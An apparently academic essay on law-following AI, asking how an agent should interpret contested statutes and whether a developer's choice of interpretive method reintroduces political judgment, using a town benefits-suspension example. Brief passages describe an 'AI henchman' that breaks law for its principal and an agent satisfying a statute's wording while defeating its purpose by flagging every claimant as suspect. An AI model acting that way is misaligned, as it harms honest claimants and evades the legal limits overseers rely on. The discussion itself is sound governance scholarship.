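# Choosing how a law-following AI reads the law, and how much discretion that leaves its developer

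## What law-following AI is, and what interpreting a law involves

Law-following AI is a proposal, made mainly by legal scholars, for AI agents that refuse illegal orders. An AI agent is a system that carries out computer tasks, such as sending messages, changing records or moving money, largely by itself. Suppose a benefits agency uses one to pay claimants. Investigators find a fraud ring in a small town, and an official orders the agent to stop all payments to claimants there for a month. The statute allows the agency to suspend "any payment it suspects to be fraudulent". Most people in the town have done nothing wrong, and the official cannot tell the honest claims from the false ones. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the order is legal, no court has ruled on it, and the payments are due on Friday.

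*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), the fullest statement of the proposal, defines a law-following agent as one that is loyal to its principal (the person or body it works for), but only within the bounds of the law. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) says the agent must refuse both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. For example, an order to collect a debt is lawful, but the agent may not break into the debtor's email to do it.

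O'Keefe and colleagues care most about AI agents obeying central parts of criminal and constitutional law and the basic law of civil wrongs. They do not propose that agents obey every law perfectly. They think the case for law-following AI is strongest where agents do the work of government officials.

O'Keefe and colleagues give their own example of a government order in a story set in 2032, where a president in a close election orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate a rival. This case is easy because no serious way of reading the law on murder makes the order legal. O'Keefe and colleagues add that the order would be unlawful even if the president were immune from prosecution, so the agent has to look at what the law forbids, not at who will be punished. But whether the order to stop a town's benefits is legal may depend on how one reads the law.

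### Obedience, values and law

In AI research, alignment means making systems behave as people want. An intent-aligned agent does what its principal intends, and if it has no other constraint, it stops the payments. O'Keefe and colleagues call such an agent an "AI henchman" if it treats the law only as a risk to its principal. A henchman may obey the law most of the time, as a drug smuggler obeys the speed limit, but it breaks the law when that serves the principal. Human officials have further reasons not to break the law. The Cambridge proceedings mention fear of prison, damage to reputation, the unpleasantness of litigation and personal morality, and an agent built only to obey would lack many of these.

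Value-alignment adds ethical limits, usually chosen by the developer, that the principal cannot override. A value-aligned agent might weigh the hardship to honest claimants against the money lost to fraud and refuse a legal order. Law-alignment replaces those ethical limits with public law, so the agent serves its principal unless the law forbids the act. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer this mostly because they think democratic law has more legitimacy than a company's values, though they do not rule out moral reasoning as well. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes alignment to law as a "lower bound" to which developers can add other limits.

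The underlying worry is political: if an agent inside a ministry refuses orders because of its developer's principles, the developer, an unelected private company, becomes a judge of which acts of government are legitimate.

Earlier writers on law-following machines mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code, so the programmers would interpret the law in advance. O'Keefe and colleagues start from the fact that language models can already read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language. This ability would let an agent follow law in general, including law that changes after the agent's release. But the agent would also have to interpret the law itself, and lawyers have never agreed on one way to do that.

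### One rule, read several ways

The usual example is a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. H.L.A. Hart, an Oxford legal philosopher, used it in a Harvard lecture published in 1958. Hart said the rule plainly keeps out cars, but asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. He concluded that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. To challenge the idea of a settled core, Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, asked whether the rule would keep out a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, that some local patriots want to put on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. An ambulance that drives in to collect someone who has collapsed raises a similar question.

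Textualism means reading a law by the ordinary meaning of its words in context, even where its purpose points elsewhere. An ambulance is a vehicle in ordinary English, and the rule against vehicles in the park contains no exception, so a strict textualist keeps the ambulance out and tells the town council to amend the rule. This sounds absurd, but *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) gives a reason to accept the occasional bad result, which is that it stops judges, bureaucrats and police officers from rewriting rules whenever they think, perhaps mistakenly, that they know better.

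Whether the text covers the truck is less clear than it seems. In one sense of the word, a vehicle has to be able to move. A tank whose moving parts are welded in place may no longer be a vehicle, but a working truck without its keys probably still is. Schauer thinks the memorial barely counts as a vehicle, since people do speak of a "disabled vehicle". So a textualist also has to use some judgment.

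Purposivism means reading a law so as to carry out the purpose for which it was enacted. Fuller argued that purpose is at work even in the easy cases. People know without thinking that a noisy car must stay out, because keeping it out serves the rule whether the aim is to keep the park quiet or to protect people strolling there. If the aim is safety, a purposivist lets the ambulance in. If the aim is quiet, the siren is what the council wanted to prevent, and the judge has to ask whether the council could have wanted quiet even if it meant letting someone die. The truck on its pedestal threatens neither quiet nor safety, so both purposes would allow it. But some citizens in Fuller's story think the memorial an eyesore, and if the council had banned vehicles to protect the view, that purpose would support keeping the truck out. A purposivist therefore has to decide which purpose to credit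 the council with, and how broadly to state it.

Fuller had a second example, which Schauer considers better because the meaning of its key word is not open to dispute. A statute imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. Police arrest a passenger who was asleep sitting upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. They also arrest a man who has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. Read literally, the statute applies to the passenger but not to the man with the blanket. Fuller sees its purpose as stopping people from using the station as a bedroom, and reading it according to that purpose reverses both results.

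Schauer cites a real case fairly similar to the ambulance example, *United States v. Kirby* (1868). A federal statute made it an offence to wilfully obstruct the mail or its carrier, and a law enforcement officer had arrested a mail carrier. The Supreme Court held that the statute did not apply, although its wording covered the arrest.

The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* (2023), written for members of the US Congress, presents textualists and purposivists as both committed to the supremacy of the legislature but divided over how judges can best respect it. Their tools also overlap. According to the report, textualist judges sometimes consider what problem Congress was trying to solve, as part of a law's context.

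Originalism holds that a text keeps the meaning it had when it was adopted. One version looks to what the drafters intended, and another to what readers at the time understood the words to mean. Originalism changes little if the council adopted the park rule last year, but if the rule dates from 1880, an originalist has to ask what people then understood by "vehicle", and whether a motor ambulance belongs to the same class as a cart. The two versions can lead to different answers about the memorial. If the council's minutes showed that the councillors agreed to welcome war relics, they would be strong evidence for someone who looks to intentions, but for someone who looks to public meaning they would at most show how people used the word. Originalism comes up most in arguments about constitutions, but its central idea also applies to ordinary statutes. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*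 (2024), the Supreme Court described a statute's meaning as "fixed at the time of enactment".

Reasoning from precedent starts with what courts have already decided. If a court once let a fire engine into the park, the ambulance seems like the same case. But someone has to decide which similarities matter. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Spring 2024* (2024), a set of course notes, describes a hypothetical in which every past case under the rule involved a thing with four wheels that runs on land and can carry a person. A judge who uses those features as the test will bar wheelchairs, the ambulance and the truck, but allow helicopters. Someone also has to choose how much weight each earlier decision gets, based on the rank of the court, whether the decision is final and how closely the facts match. This is called precedent weighting.

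In some fields of law, the rules come from judges' decisions, and there a court can go further by changing the rule. Schauer has little doubt that if "no vehicles in the park" had been a judge-made rule, Hart would have expected a judge to simply add "except for war memorials."

Judges also use canons of construction, which are presumptions applied alongside these approaches. The Congressional Research Service's *Canons of Construction* (2025) divides them into semantic canons, which concern how people use language, and substantive canons, which favour certain outcomes. One semantic canon holds that mentioning one thing excludes others. If the park rule read "no vehicles except gardeners' carts", that canon would count against exempting the ambulance, because the council evidently thought about exceptions and did not include it. The rule of lenity, a substantive canon, has courts resolve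 ambiguities in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. If breaking the park rule were a crime, lenity might help the patriots, since people can reasonably argue about whether their truck is a vehicle. It would not help the ambulance driver, because an ambulance is clearly a vehicle.

Canons can also conflict. There is one for applying a list's closing phrase to every item and another for applying it only to the last. The Supreme Court has reached both results. In a statute about equipment that can "store or produce" telephone numbers "using" a number generator, it applied the closing phrase to both verbs. In a statute listing "aggravated sexual abuse, sexual abuse, or abusive sexual conduct involving a minor", it applied "involving a minor" only to the last item. According to the Congressional Research Service, the choice depends on context, including punctuation, the structure of the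 statute and how similar the listed items are.

An agent in government service would certainly meet constitutional questions, which bring in further methods of interpretation. The Federation of American Scientists (2018), summarising another report for Congress, lists eight common modes of constitutional interpretation, including moral reasoning and national identity. Different modes may yield different results.

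### Hard questions and indeterminate ones

Some legal questions, like long calculations, can be tedious to work through but have an answer. Suppose the park rule bans "vehicles as defined in section 4 of the Road Traffic Act", the legislature has amended section 4 six times since, and somebody wants to ride an electric scooter through the gate. Under another canon, a reference to a specific provision adopts that provision as it stood when the referring law passed, regardless of later amendments. Someone therefore has to find the version of section 4 in force when the park rule passed and check whether its definition covers the scooter.

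An indeterminate question may have no right answer. Suppose the bare rule is applied to a bicycle, there are no earlier cases, and the council wanted both quiet and safety. A bicycle is nearly silent but can knock a child over, so a lawyer could consult every permitted source and still have equally good arguments on each side. Some laws are indeterminate almost throughout. Schauer's examples include the constitutional ban on "unreasonable" searches and a speed rule that required only that driving be reasonable and prudent.

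Careful drafting cannot remove the problem either. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann used "open texture" to describe how even a precise word can become vague when something unforeseen happens. Schauer illustrates this with J.L. Austin's example of a bird that passes every test for being a goldfinch and then explodes, which leaves it unclear whether the word "goldfinch" still applies.

Legal theorists disagree about how common indeterminate questions are, and whether any exist. Hart thought that judges in the penumbra exercise discretion and act rather like legislators. Fuller expected a law's purpose to give them more guidance than Hart did. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the question open, noting only that an agent might conclude that the law in a given case is "genuinely indeterminate" and not merely hard to discern.

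The interpretive method also affects which questions count as difficult. A strict textualist finds the ambulance case easy because the words clearly keep the ambulance out, but a purposivist who is unsure what the council was trying to achieve may find no clear answer.

The distinction matters to someone who has to act because research helps with a hard question but not with an indeterminate one, where someone has to choose. The two can be difficult to tell apart. An agent that finds strong arguments on both sides may have missed a decisive case, or there may be no such case. Either kind of question is called unsettled when competent lawyers disagree about it and no court with final authority has ruled. The order to stop the town's benefits raises an unsettled question, whether it is hard or indeterminate.

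### What a designer has to choose

Kolt and colleagues set out the decisions involved in aligning a system to legal rules, and O'Keefe and colleagues end with a list of open questions that covers much of the same ground. Between them, and with the unsettled cases added, a developer who wants a law-following agent has at least these choices to make:

- Which laws the agent must follow. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that avoiding murder matters a good deal more than avoiding jaywalking, and that binding an agent to literally every law may be too burdensome.
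- Which jurisdiction's law applies. Candidates include the place where the agent operates, where its servers stand, and where its developer or user is.
- Which interpretive method the agent uses, including how it weighs precedents and canons. The developer might instead have it predict what a court would decide.
- How confident the agent must be that an act is legal before it goes ahead. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that an agent should never take an action that it predicts may be unlawful.
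- What the agent does by default when it cannot tell whether an order is legal. It could comply, refuse, stand aside, or refer the matter to a person.

The concern here is the method and the default. Existing law already helps with jurisdiction, since it has established rules for deciding which country's or state's law governs a dispute. A legislature could list the laws that agents must follow. There is less help with the method, because judges on the same court disagree about it, and with the default, because it applies exactly where the law gives no clear answer. On the method, the Cambridge proceedings ask whether a law-following AI should be a textualist or a purposivist, and answer that law-following "requires explicit design decisions about legal interpretation and values".

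Such decisions can change how an agent responds to the benefits order. A textualist agent might refuse because the statute covers a payment that the agency suspects, and nobody suspects most of these payments in particular. A purposivist agent might comply if it took the statute's aim to be stopping fraud quickly, but would refuse if it took the aim to be protecting honest claimants from careless officials. An agent that could not decide would fall back on its default. In each case the developer's choices, perhaps made years earlier and without any opinion about the town, have helped determine whether the town gets its money on Friday.

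Residual discretion is the power to affect outcomes that a developer keeps after committing its system to follow the law. Any design will leave some, because someone has to build the agent. The question is how much and what kind remains, and specifically whether basing refusals on public law removes the developer's political judgment or only moves it into the choice of a method and a default.

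## The case that choosing a method gives political judgment back to the developer

The relocation objection challenges the main argument for law-alignment, that democratic law has more legitimacy than a company's values. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate that argument with an episode from early 2024. Google had tuned its image generator, Gemini, to show a wider range of people. Gemini then portrayed German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse, and refused to draw a "white couple" while drawing couples of other races. Many critics saw the politics of Google's employees in the results. A company that binds its agents to law does not write that law, but it still chooses how the agents read it, and the relocation objection holds that this choice is political too.

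### Five premises

The objection rests on five premises:

1. A legal text decides nothing until someone reads it by some method.
2. In contested cases, different methods can give different answers.
3. The orders most worth refusing are often contested.
4. Someone has to fix the method before the agent starts work, and today that is the developer.
5. The developer can foresee the political effects of the method.

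If all five hold, a developer that picks a method is knowingly helping to decide which disputed government orders its agents carry out.

The claim that a text needs a reader is a conceptual one, and it applies even to easy cases, such as the car in the park or the order to assassinate a rival. Someone has to interpret the law in those cases too, but every serious method gives the same answer. If all cases were like these, choosing the method would give the developer no power worth worrying about.

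The example of the ambulance at the park gate shows that different methods can lead to different results, but we need evidence from courts to know how often this happens in real disputes.

The premise about contested orders is plausible, but it needs evidence too. Officials seldom order what they think is plainly criminal, and government lawyers often see important orders first, so the doubtful orders that reach an agent will tend to come with a legal argument. The order to stop the town's benefits, for example, relies on the phrase "any payment it suspects to be fraudulent". But the orders that people fear most, such as orders to kill opponents or seize power, are plainly illegal. If those are the orders most worth refusing, the choice of method matters much less.

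The developer currently chooses the method, but a legislature could prescribe one instead. The objection would then apply to the legislature, which is at least accountable to voters.

The argument needs its premise about foresight, because without foresight the developer has influence but exercises no political judgment. A company that picked textualism because it is easier to test would still affect what governments can do, much as a road builder affects house prices. Rough foresight does seem possible. A developer could not have predicted the order about this town, but if it tells its agent to apply the rule of lenity, which favours criminal defendants, it can predict that the agent will classify fewer orders as criminal and so refuse fewer of them. It can also predict that a textualist agent will hold officials to narrow wording and let them make full use of broad wording. It is harder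 to predict which political party will gain, because that depends on who wrote the statutes and who is in office.

Even if all five premises are true, they show only that some political judgment returns to the developer. A developer limited to methods that lawyers recognise cannot make its agent refuse an order just because its staff find the order distasteful, whereas value-alignment would allow that. The stronger claim, that anchoring refusal in law moves the developer's judgment without reducing it, would be true only if the choice of method determined the outcome in most of the cases that matter.

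### Who has raised it, and how far they went

Parts of the argument come from people who support law-following AI. In Lawfare's proceedings, contributors ask whether an agent should be a textualist or a purposivist as they discuss the risks of automated compliance, drawing on a session by Jakob Merane, who has studied the automated enforcement of data protection law. They also ask how an agent should resolve trade-offs when a rule divides benefits between groups, such as consumers and corporations. They add that law-following requires explicit design decisions and also requires people to be comfortable with the "automatic, large-scale execution of such choices".

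They do not say who should make these decisions, or that having to make them defeats the proposal. The proceedings record no consensus among the participants. Lawfare lists O'Keefe among the authors.

Kolt and colleagues include "interpretive method" in a table of design decisions, with textualism, originalism and formalism grouped on one side and purposivism and intentionalism on the other. For jurisdiction, the table refers designers to established legal principles, but for interpretive method it only lists the options. They also ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users have the authority to settle jurisdiction, but they do not ask this about the method. They deliberately take no side between theories of law.

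They also complain that companies write the principles for their own AI systems, often opaquely and with too little public input. The same complaint would apply to a company that chose an interpretive method in private.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher whom O'Keefe and colleagues quote in a footnote, is more demanding. He accepts that democracies usually make law legitimately, but points out that someone must interpret a written law before applying it, and that people often disagree about how. In his view, law is legitimate only when its interpreter is "democratically appointed or subject to democratic critique", so a legal system with human decision-makers must remain part of the process. A developer's employees are not democratically appointed, and whether they are open to democratic criticism depends on whether outsiders can find out which method they chose. Hendrycks does not conclude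 that AI systems should ignore the law, and O'Keefe and colleagues cite the passage to support their point that law, unlike ethics, has procedures for settling disputes.

Of the critics, Hernandez Delgado (2025) comes closest to stating the whole objection. *The Law-Following AI Framework* argues that O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that aims at the letter may find a way to satisfy a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. In the benefits case, the agent might enter a suspicion of fraud against every claimant in the town and then stop the payments. An agent that aims at the spirit has to infer the purpose behind a rule, which Hernandez Delgado thinks in practice "collapses back into value alignment".

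That goes too far, because a purposivist agent looks for the legislature's purpose and may well find that the legislature wanted something its developer dislikes. But where the purpose is disputed, as in the benefits case, the agent needs some way to choose, which the developer's training will have supplied.

### Whether the law dictates a method

A developer can choose how an AI reads the law only if the law itself does not dictate a method. The best-known argument that it does not is *There Is Nothing That Interpretation Just Is* (2015), by the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein, which argues that the idea of interpretation does not commit anyone to a particular method. If a friend suggests meeting at "my favorite restaurant", people ask which restaurant she has in mind rather than consult the critics. But they look for her intention for a practical reason, since otherwise they would not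 meet, and someone reading a constitution may have other aims. Sunstein notes that even originalists are split between intentions and public meaning, which suggests that the concept of interpretation does not determine the method.

Sunstein does accept one limit: a judge who ignores the authoritative text is not interpreting it. Within that limit, supporters of a method have to show that it would make the legal system better. Sunstein writes mainly about the US Constitution, but says in a footnote that the same analysis applies to statutes.

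Sunstein compares methods by their decision costs, which are the burdens of working out an answer, and their error costs, which are the harm done by bad answers. A court that upheld every law unless it clearly violated the Constitution would have low decision costs, because it would uphold nearly everything, but it might let some bad laws through. People disagree, however, about which results are bad. If a method implies that the Constitution protects no right of privacy, some lawyers will count that against the method and others in its favour. Sunstein concludes that some arguments about method are really arguments about which results count as errors.

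The relocation objection has its strongest support in cases where the methods give different results. Suppose a developer tests two versions of its agent on the benefits order, and the purposivist version stops the payments while the textualist version makes them. Unless the developer simply assumes one of the methods, it can't call either result an error without deciding how much hardship to honest claimants is acceptable to catch a fraud ring, which officials and legislators are supposed to decide.

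Copying the method judges use would not remove the problem, even if judges agreed on one. Sunstein thinks the right method depends on the strengths and weaknesses of the institutions involved, above all courts and legislatures. Even *Reply*, a scathing response in the Michigan Law Review to an earlier article by Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule, calls it "correct but obvious" that judicial interpretation should take account of its institutional setting. Unlike a judge, an AI agent in a benefits office hears no argument from the other side. It may also be much better than a judge at finding statutes but worse at noticing that a witness is lying. A method that suits a judge may therefore not suit the agent, and someone has to decide whether it does.

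Some scholars deny that interpreters are free to choose a method. Ekins, in *Objects of Interpretation*, replies to Sunstein that a constitution is an intentional act of lawmaking, and that the main point of interpreting it is to understand what its makers meant to convey. Sunstein (2017), in *Formalism in Constitutional Theory*, answers that intended meaning is one candidate among several and that we cannot choose between them by definition. Urbina (2024), reviewing a later book by Sunstein, reports that it also holds that the Constitution does not require any single theory of interpretation.

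Another originalist reply, Law & Liberty's *Unmooring the Constitution*, holds that the Constitution comes with interpretive rules, and that the right answer to a question is the one an informed observer who knew those rules would reach. It reports no known gaps in the Constitution. If this view is right, a developer can choose the wrong method, just as it can get a date wrong. But the developer would first have to decide that this view is right and Sunstein's is wrong, which legal scholars have not settled.

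### What kind of discretion the developer has

The legal philosopher Dworkin's distinction between strong and weak discretion, in *The Model of Rules* (1967), offers a way to describe the developer's position. Dworkin used the example of a sergeant picking soldiers for a patrol. If the orders are to take any five men, the sergeant has strong discretion, because the orders contain no standard for choosing. If the orders are to take the five most experienced men, and it is hard to tell who they are, the sergeant has only weak discretion. The sergeant must use judgment but can get the answer wrong. Dworkin also called discretion weak in another sense when nobody can review an official's decision, as with some rulings by a sports umpire.

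If Sunstein is right, a developer choosing among recognised methods has something close to strong discretion unless a legislature gives it a standard. It must still take legal texts into account, but the law does not specify which method to use. Strong discretion would not excuse a careless or biased choice, since Dworkin thought people could still criticise the sergeant for choosing stupidly or maliciously. If the originalists are right, the developer has weak discretion, because there is a correct method to find. On either view, if nobody reviews the choice, the developer's decision is also final, at least until a court or legislature intervenes.

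Dworkin himself denied that judges have strong discretion, arguing that legal principles bind them even where the rules give no clear answer. Christie's *The Model of Principles* (1968) rejects both this conclusion and the division of law into rules and principles.

A defender of law-following AI might still hope to use Dworkin's view, which implies that the law always gives the developer something to aim at, but the agent would then have to do a good deal of moral reasoning. As Sunstein explains, Dworkin thought that an interpreter must fit the existing legal materials and also make them the best they can be, like a novelist adding the fifth chapter to a book that four others have begun. Making the law "the best it can be" requires a view of what is good. Boeglin (2026), who defends using law to align AI in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, also accepts that legal reasoning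 has to draw on normative ideas from outside the law. So the objection doesn't depend on the developer having strong discretion, since weak discretion over a morally loaded question is enough to bring some political judgment back.

### One method in every copy

Judges and officials also use contestable methods to read the law, but they don't all use the same one, whereas a developer can put a single method into every copy of its agent.

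Suppose 100 benefits offices receive the same disputed order to stop payments, and in each office a legal adviser has a 60 per cent chance of approving it, independently of the others. On average 60 offices will stop payments, and about 95 times in 100 the number will be between 50 and 70. Now suppose all 100 offices use one agent, and there is a 60 per cent chance that its developer chose a method that approves the order. The average is still 60, but the actual number is either 0 or 100. If the method is mistaken, every office gets it wrong. The offices also never disagree, and a higher court or legislature often learns from such disagreement that a question needs settling.

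The example exaggerates the difference. Advisers in one government share guidance and superiors, so they do not decide independently, and offices may buy agents from more than one company. People also usually want law to be uniform. It would be unfair for a claimant to lose a month's money because of which side of a county line she lives on, and supreme courts exist partly to prevent that. But it matters where the uniform reading comes from. A supreme court imposes one after hearing both sides, and it publishes its reasons.

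O'Keefe and colleagues see a similar danger on the judicial side. They warn that if a single district judge could change how every law-following agent interprets the law, the system would amplify the peculiar legal philosophies of individual judges and spread their mistakes. They suggest that randomly chosen panels of judges from around the country should hear such disputes first. If one judge's philosophy is too narrow a base for the conduct of every agent, one company's choice of method is at least as narrow, and no panel hears argument about that choice.

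A developer that specifies no method for reading the law leaves the choice to its own training process, where outsiders will find it harder to see and criticise. *Law-Following AI 1* (O'Keefe, 2022) gives an early definition of a law-following AI that has the system comply with laws "using legal interpretative techniques" but leaves open which ones. An agent given no method still has to read the statute when the benefits order arrives. How it does so will depend on its training, including the texts it learned from and the answers the developer rewarded.

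A developer that doesn't specify a method may exercise less political judgment than one that does, if it has never measured its model's leanings and so cannot foresee their effects. But once testing has shown the developer how its model tends to read statutes, leaving that tendency in place when it could easily be changed is a decision to keep it.

### The comparison with a company's lawyers

The obvious reply is that every large company employs people who interpret the law. A bank's lawyers decide whether to read a regulation cautiously or aggressively, and the bank acts on their reading. Few people would say the lawyers have taken over the government's job. Boeglin makes the related point that a legally aligned AI uses law only to guide its own conduct, whereas a judge resolves disputes in a way that binds others. On this view, an agent's method of reading the law, like a bank lawyer's,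 needs no special democratic authority.

This reply seems right for most private uses. In Boeglin's example, a customer asks an AI assistant to book a hotel room, and the law stops the assistant from blackmailing the hotelier for a better rate. The choice of method hardly matters there. Even where a reading of the law is debatable, the customer can usually book the room in person or use another company's assistant.

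An agent that pays benefits is different, because its own actions determine whether other people get their money. A lawyer advising the benefits agency writes a memo, and the director can overrule the lawyer, ask for a second opinion or wait. If an agent with authority to stop payments concludes that the order is legal, the payments stop. If it concludes that the order is illegal, it refuses a public official's instruction because of a reading that the developer influenced. Either decision can take effect without anyone reviewing the legal reasoning first.

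Automation can also change what a law does in practice. Lawfare's proceedings note that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, and cite a speed camera that Zurich scrapped after it produced millions in fines. They also warn that automated compliance could cause rarely enforced rules to have effects that legislators never intended. Similarly, a questionable reading of a benefits statute may do little damage when a few lawyers hold it, but much more when every payment depends on it.

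Tax software already applies one reading of a disputed deduction to many customers, and few people regard its makers as a political power, so scale alone does not make the AI developer's position unusual. But a taxpayer can change the entry, and the tax authority can challenge the return and take the dispute to court.

The strongest part of the rejoinder is that no similar route exists. A claimant in the town might sue the agency over the order, but probably not in time for Friday, and the suit would be about whether the order was legal, not about the developer's decision to build a textualist agent. An official whose order the agent wrongly refused may have even less recourse. O'Keefe and colleagues observe that many of the rules binding the executive will probably never come before a court. But the lack of a route depends on how a government sets up its agents. If the agency could put a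 disputed reading before a judge on Thursday, the developer's choice of method would matter much less to the town.

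## The case that law leaves the developer little to decide

A defender of law-following AI can accept that the developer has to choose how its agents read the law and still hold that this choice gives the developer little power. On this view, most legal questions have the same answer whichever method of interpretation the agent uses, and where the methods give different answers, the law often settles which method applies.

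### Law compared with a company's values

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that law is not perfectly legitimate, but argue that in a republic it has more legitimacy than any other single source of values. They cite the United States, where two chambers with different electorates must approve a law, so it needs wide agreement to pass. Courts can strike it down if it violates the Constitution, and independent judges interpret it.

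O'Keefe and colleagues also think law is easier to work with than ethics. People broadly agree that constitutions, statutes, regulations and court decisions are the authoritative sources of law, but no similar list exists for ethics. Legal rules tend to be clearer than ethical maxims. Lawyers often disagree, but it is still easier to judge the soundness of a legal argument than of an ethical one. If a legal disagreement persists, a court can settle it with authority, which nobody can do for ethics.

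When an AI company writes a principle for its systems, such as Kolt and colleagues' example of "uphold fairness", it may supply only a few short scenarios as guidance. Courts, by contrast, have applied many legal rules to thousands of real disputes and published their reasons. Kolt and colleagues concede that law is often ambiguous and contested, but they point out that every set of rules in ordinary language has this problem, including those that companies write.

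The relocation objection also applies to value-alignment. A company that tells its agent to be fair has to choose both the principle and how the agent will interpret it, whereas a company that tells its agent to follow the law chooses only the interpretation.

The claim is that following the law leaves a developer less discretion than relying on its own values, as the benefits order illustrates. A developer that relied on its own values could train its agent never to withhold income from people who have done nothing wrong. That agent would refuse the order even if the statute expressly allowed it and the country's highest court had upheld it, whereas a law-following agent would have to comply. A court ruling would also change how a law-following agent handled the next such order, but courts have no procedure for correcting a company's view of fairness. To refute O'Keefe and colleagues, a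 critic would therefore have to show that choosing how the agent reads the law gives the developer about as much power as choosing the agent's values, not just that it leaves the developer some discretion.

The argument's weak point is that a law gets its legitimacy from what legislators agreed on. In the benefits case, they agreed on the words "any payment it suspects to be fraudulent" but may never have considered an order covering a whole town. If the developer's method decides whether those words cover such an order, the legislators' votes give that decision little support. The developer is still limited to answers that the legal materials can support, but within that limit its method partly determines the answer.

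### Why most legal questions are easy

How much this matters depends on how often the legal materials support more than one answer. Baude and Sachs (2017), in *The Law of Interpretation*, warn that court cases make the law look less settled than it is. If a statute clearly entitles someone to a payment, the agency pays and nobody sues. Disputes tend to reach court when both sides have a chance of winning. Quoting Schauer's *Easy Cases* (1985), Baude and Sachs point out that people who study only cases selected for being close will never see law or language make much difference to the result.

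The effect can be large. Suppose a benefits agency makes 10,000 decisions, and the main interpretive methods give different results in 100 of them. If half of those 100 go to court, along with one in a thousand of the rest, courts will hear about 60 cases, and the methods will give different results in 50 of them. Someone who read only the court reports would think that the method usually matters, although it matters in only one decision in a hundred. Any study of how often judges' methods conflict has to allow for this.

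Baude and Sachs add that some questions seem easy only because lawyers have absorbed the answer. For example, no lawyer thinks that a new criminal statute abolishes the defence of duress just by not mentioning it, or that judges should search senators' private diaries to find out what a statute means. An agent trained on ordinary legal materials would probably pick up these conventions too, without its developer having to choose them.

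The order to assassinate a political rival is easy in this sense. A textualist would find that the killing falls within the ordinary meaning of the murder statute, and a purposivist would find that the statute exists to prevent such killings. An originalist would have no reason to think that the word "murder" ever excluded such killings, and a lawyer looking for precedents would find none that allows an official to kill an opponent. American law does excuse officials for certain acts they do as part of their duties, which is why police officers can seize drugs without being guilty of possessing them. But that excuse does not cover killing an election candidate under any recognised method. The agent will refuse the order whichever of these methods the developer chooses, so the choice gives the developer no power over the outcome.

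An official who wanted the rival dead could make the case look harder by describing the rival in the order as the commander of an armed group about to attack, so that the law of armed conflict seems to apply. The answer would then depend mainly on whether the description was true, which no method of interpretation can settle. The developer would still influence the result through how readily the agent believes officials, but that is a choice about evidence, not about how to read law.

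The argument from easy cases is therefore strong for the worst orders, but it doesn't apply to the order to stop the town's benefits, because lawyers disagree about what the statute allows.

### Legal rules about how to read law

For harder cases, the strongest defence is that which method of interpretation to use is itself a legal question. If it is, a developer that wants its agent to follow the law should look up the method, as it would look up the speed limit.

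Baude and Sachs make this argument against Sunstein, among others. They agree with him that the idea of interpretation does not require a particular method, but they deny that judges must therefore choose one on policy grounds. The idea of a narcotic does not determine how severely to punish possession either, yet judges look up the penalty that the law sets rather than work out the best drug policy for each defendant.

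In an English contract case from 1864, for example, two parties agreed on a shipment of cotton on a ship called the *Peerless*. Two ships had that name and sailed months apart, and each party had a different one in mind. Closer study of the contract would not reveal which ship it meant. Under the *Second Restatement of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, a judge instead asks whether one party had reason to know what the other meant and, if so, interprets the contract against that party. The judge can then decide the case without pretending to find a shared meaning or inventing a policy.

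Legislatures make such rules for statutes too. Suppose Congress passes a law, repeals it with a second law, and later repeals the second law. Lawyers could reasonably argue that the original law comes back into force or that it stays repealed. Under the judge-made common law, it came back. In 1871 Congress chose the opposite rule, so the original law now stays repealed unless Congress expressly revives it. Congress has also provided that singular words normally include the plural, and vice versa. The medieval English Parliament had no such rule and had to revise a statute about stealing "horses" to cover the theft of one horse.

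Many of the rules are unwritten, and Baude and Sachs use one to explain why an ambulance may enter the park. They think an ambulance is plainly a vehicle. A gatekeeper who had let one in would be lying if he told the park's owner that no vehicles had come in that day. But the common law excuses officials for certain acts they do as part of their duties, and courts do not assume that a new rule abolishes such excuses just because it doesn't mention them. On this account, a judge can give the word "vehicle" its ordinary meaning and still let the ambulance in, so a case that seemed to divide textualists from purposivists has one legal answer.

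Baude and Sachs also describe closure rules, which decide a case when other legal arguments leave it in doubt. One is lenity, and another requires courts to read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. In general, a party that needs a statute to be clear loses if the statute is unclear. If people disagree even about the closure rules, the legal system can still resolve the dispute by giving someone the last word, as when five Supreme Court justices outvote four.

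Closure rules are promising for AI because they cover the cases where a developer would otherwise have the most freedom, but they are hard to apply to the benefits order. The agency can stop the payments only if the statute gives it that power, so if the statute is hopelessly unclear, perhaps the agency should lose and the town should get its money. But a claimant who sues for a missed payment is the plaintiff, and a plaintiff who cannot show a right to the money normally loses. On Friday there is no lawsuit, and so no plaintiff. Courts developed these rules for lawsuits, so someone has to decide how an agent should use them outside one.

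### The objection from American practice

The practice of US federal courts weakens the claim that the law settles which method of interpretation to use. Lower courts must follow the Supreme Court's decision about what a word in a statute means, but federal courts do not generally treat the method behind that decision as binding in later cases about other statutes. A judge who relied mainly on the statute's text in a tax case can rely more on the statute's purpose in a later pollution case without overruling the earlier decision.

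Baude and Sachs themselves call the American approach "decidedly impure". They say that courts read a statute as if one legislator who knew the whole legal code had written it. This approach rules out some extreme methods, such as giving a statute no effect because the legislators who voted for it disagreed about its meaning. But it does not determine how much weight a developer's agent should give to purpose when the text is broad.

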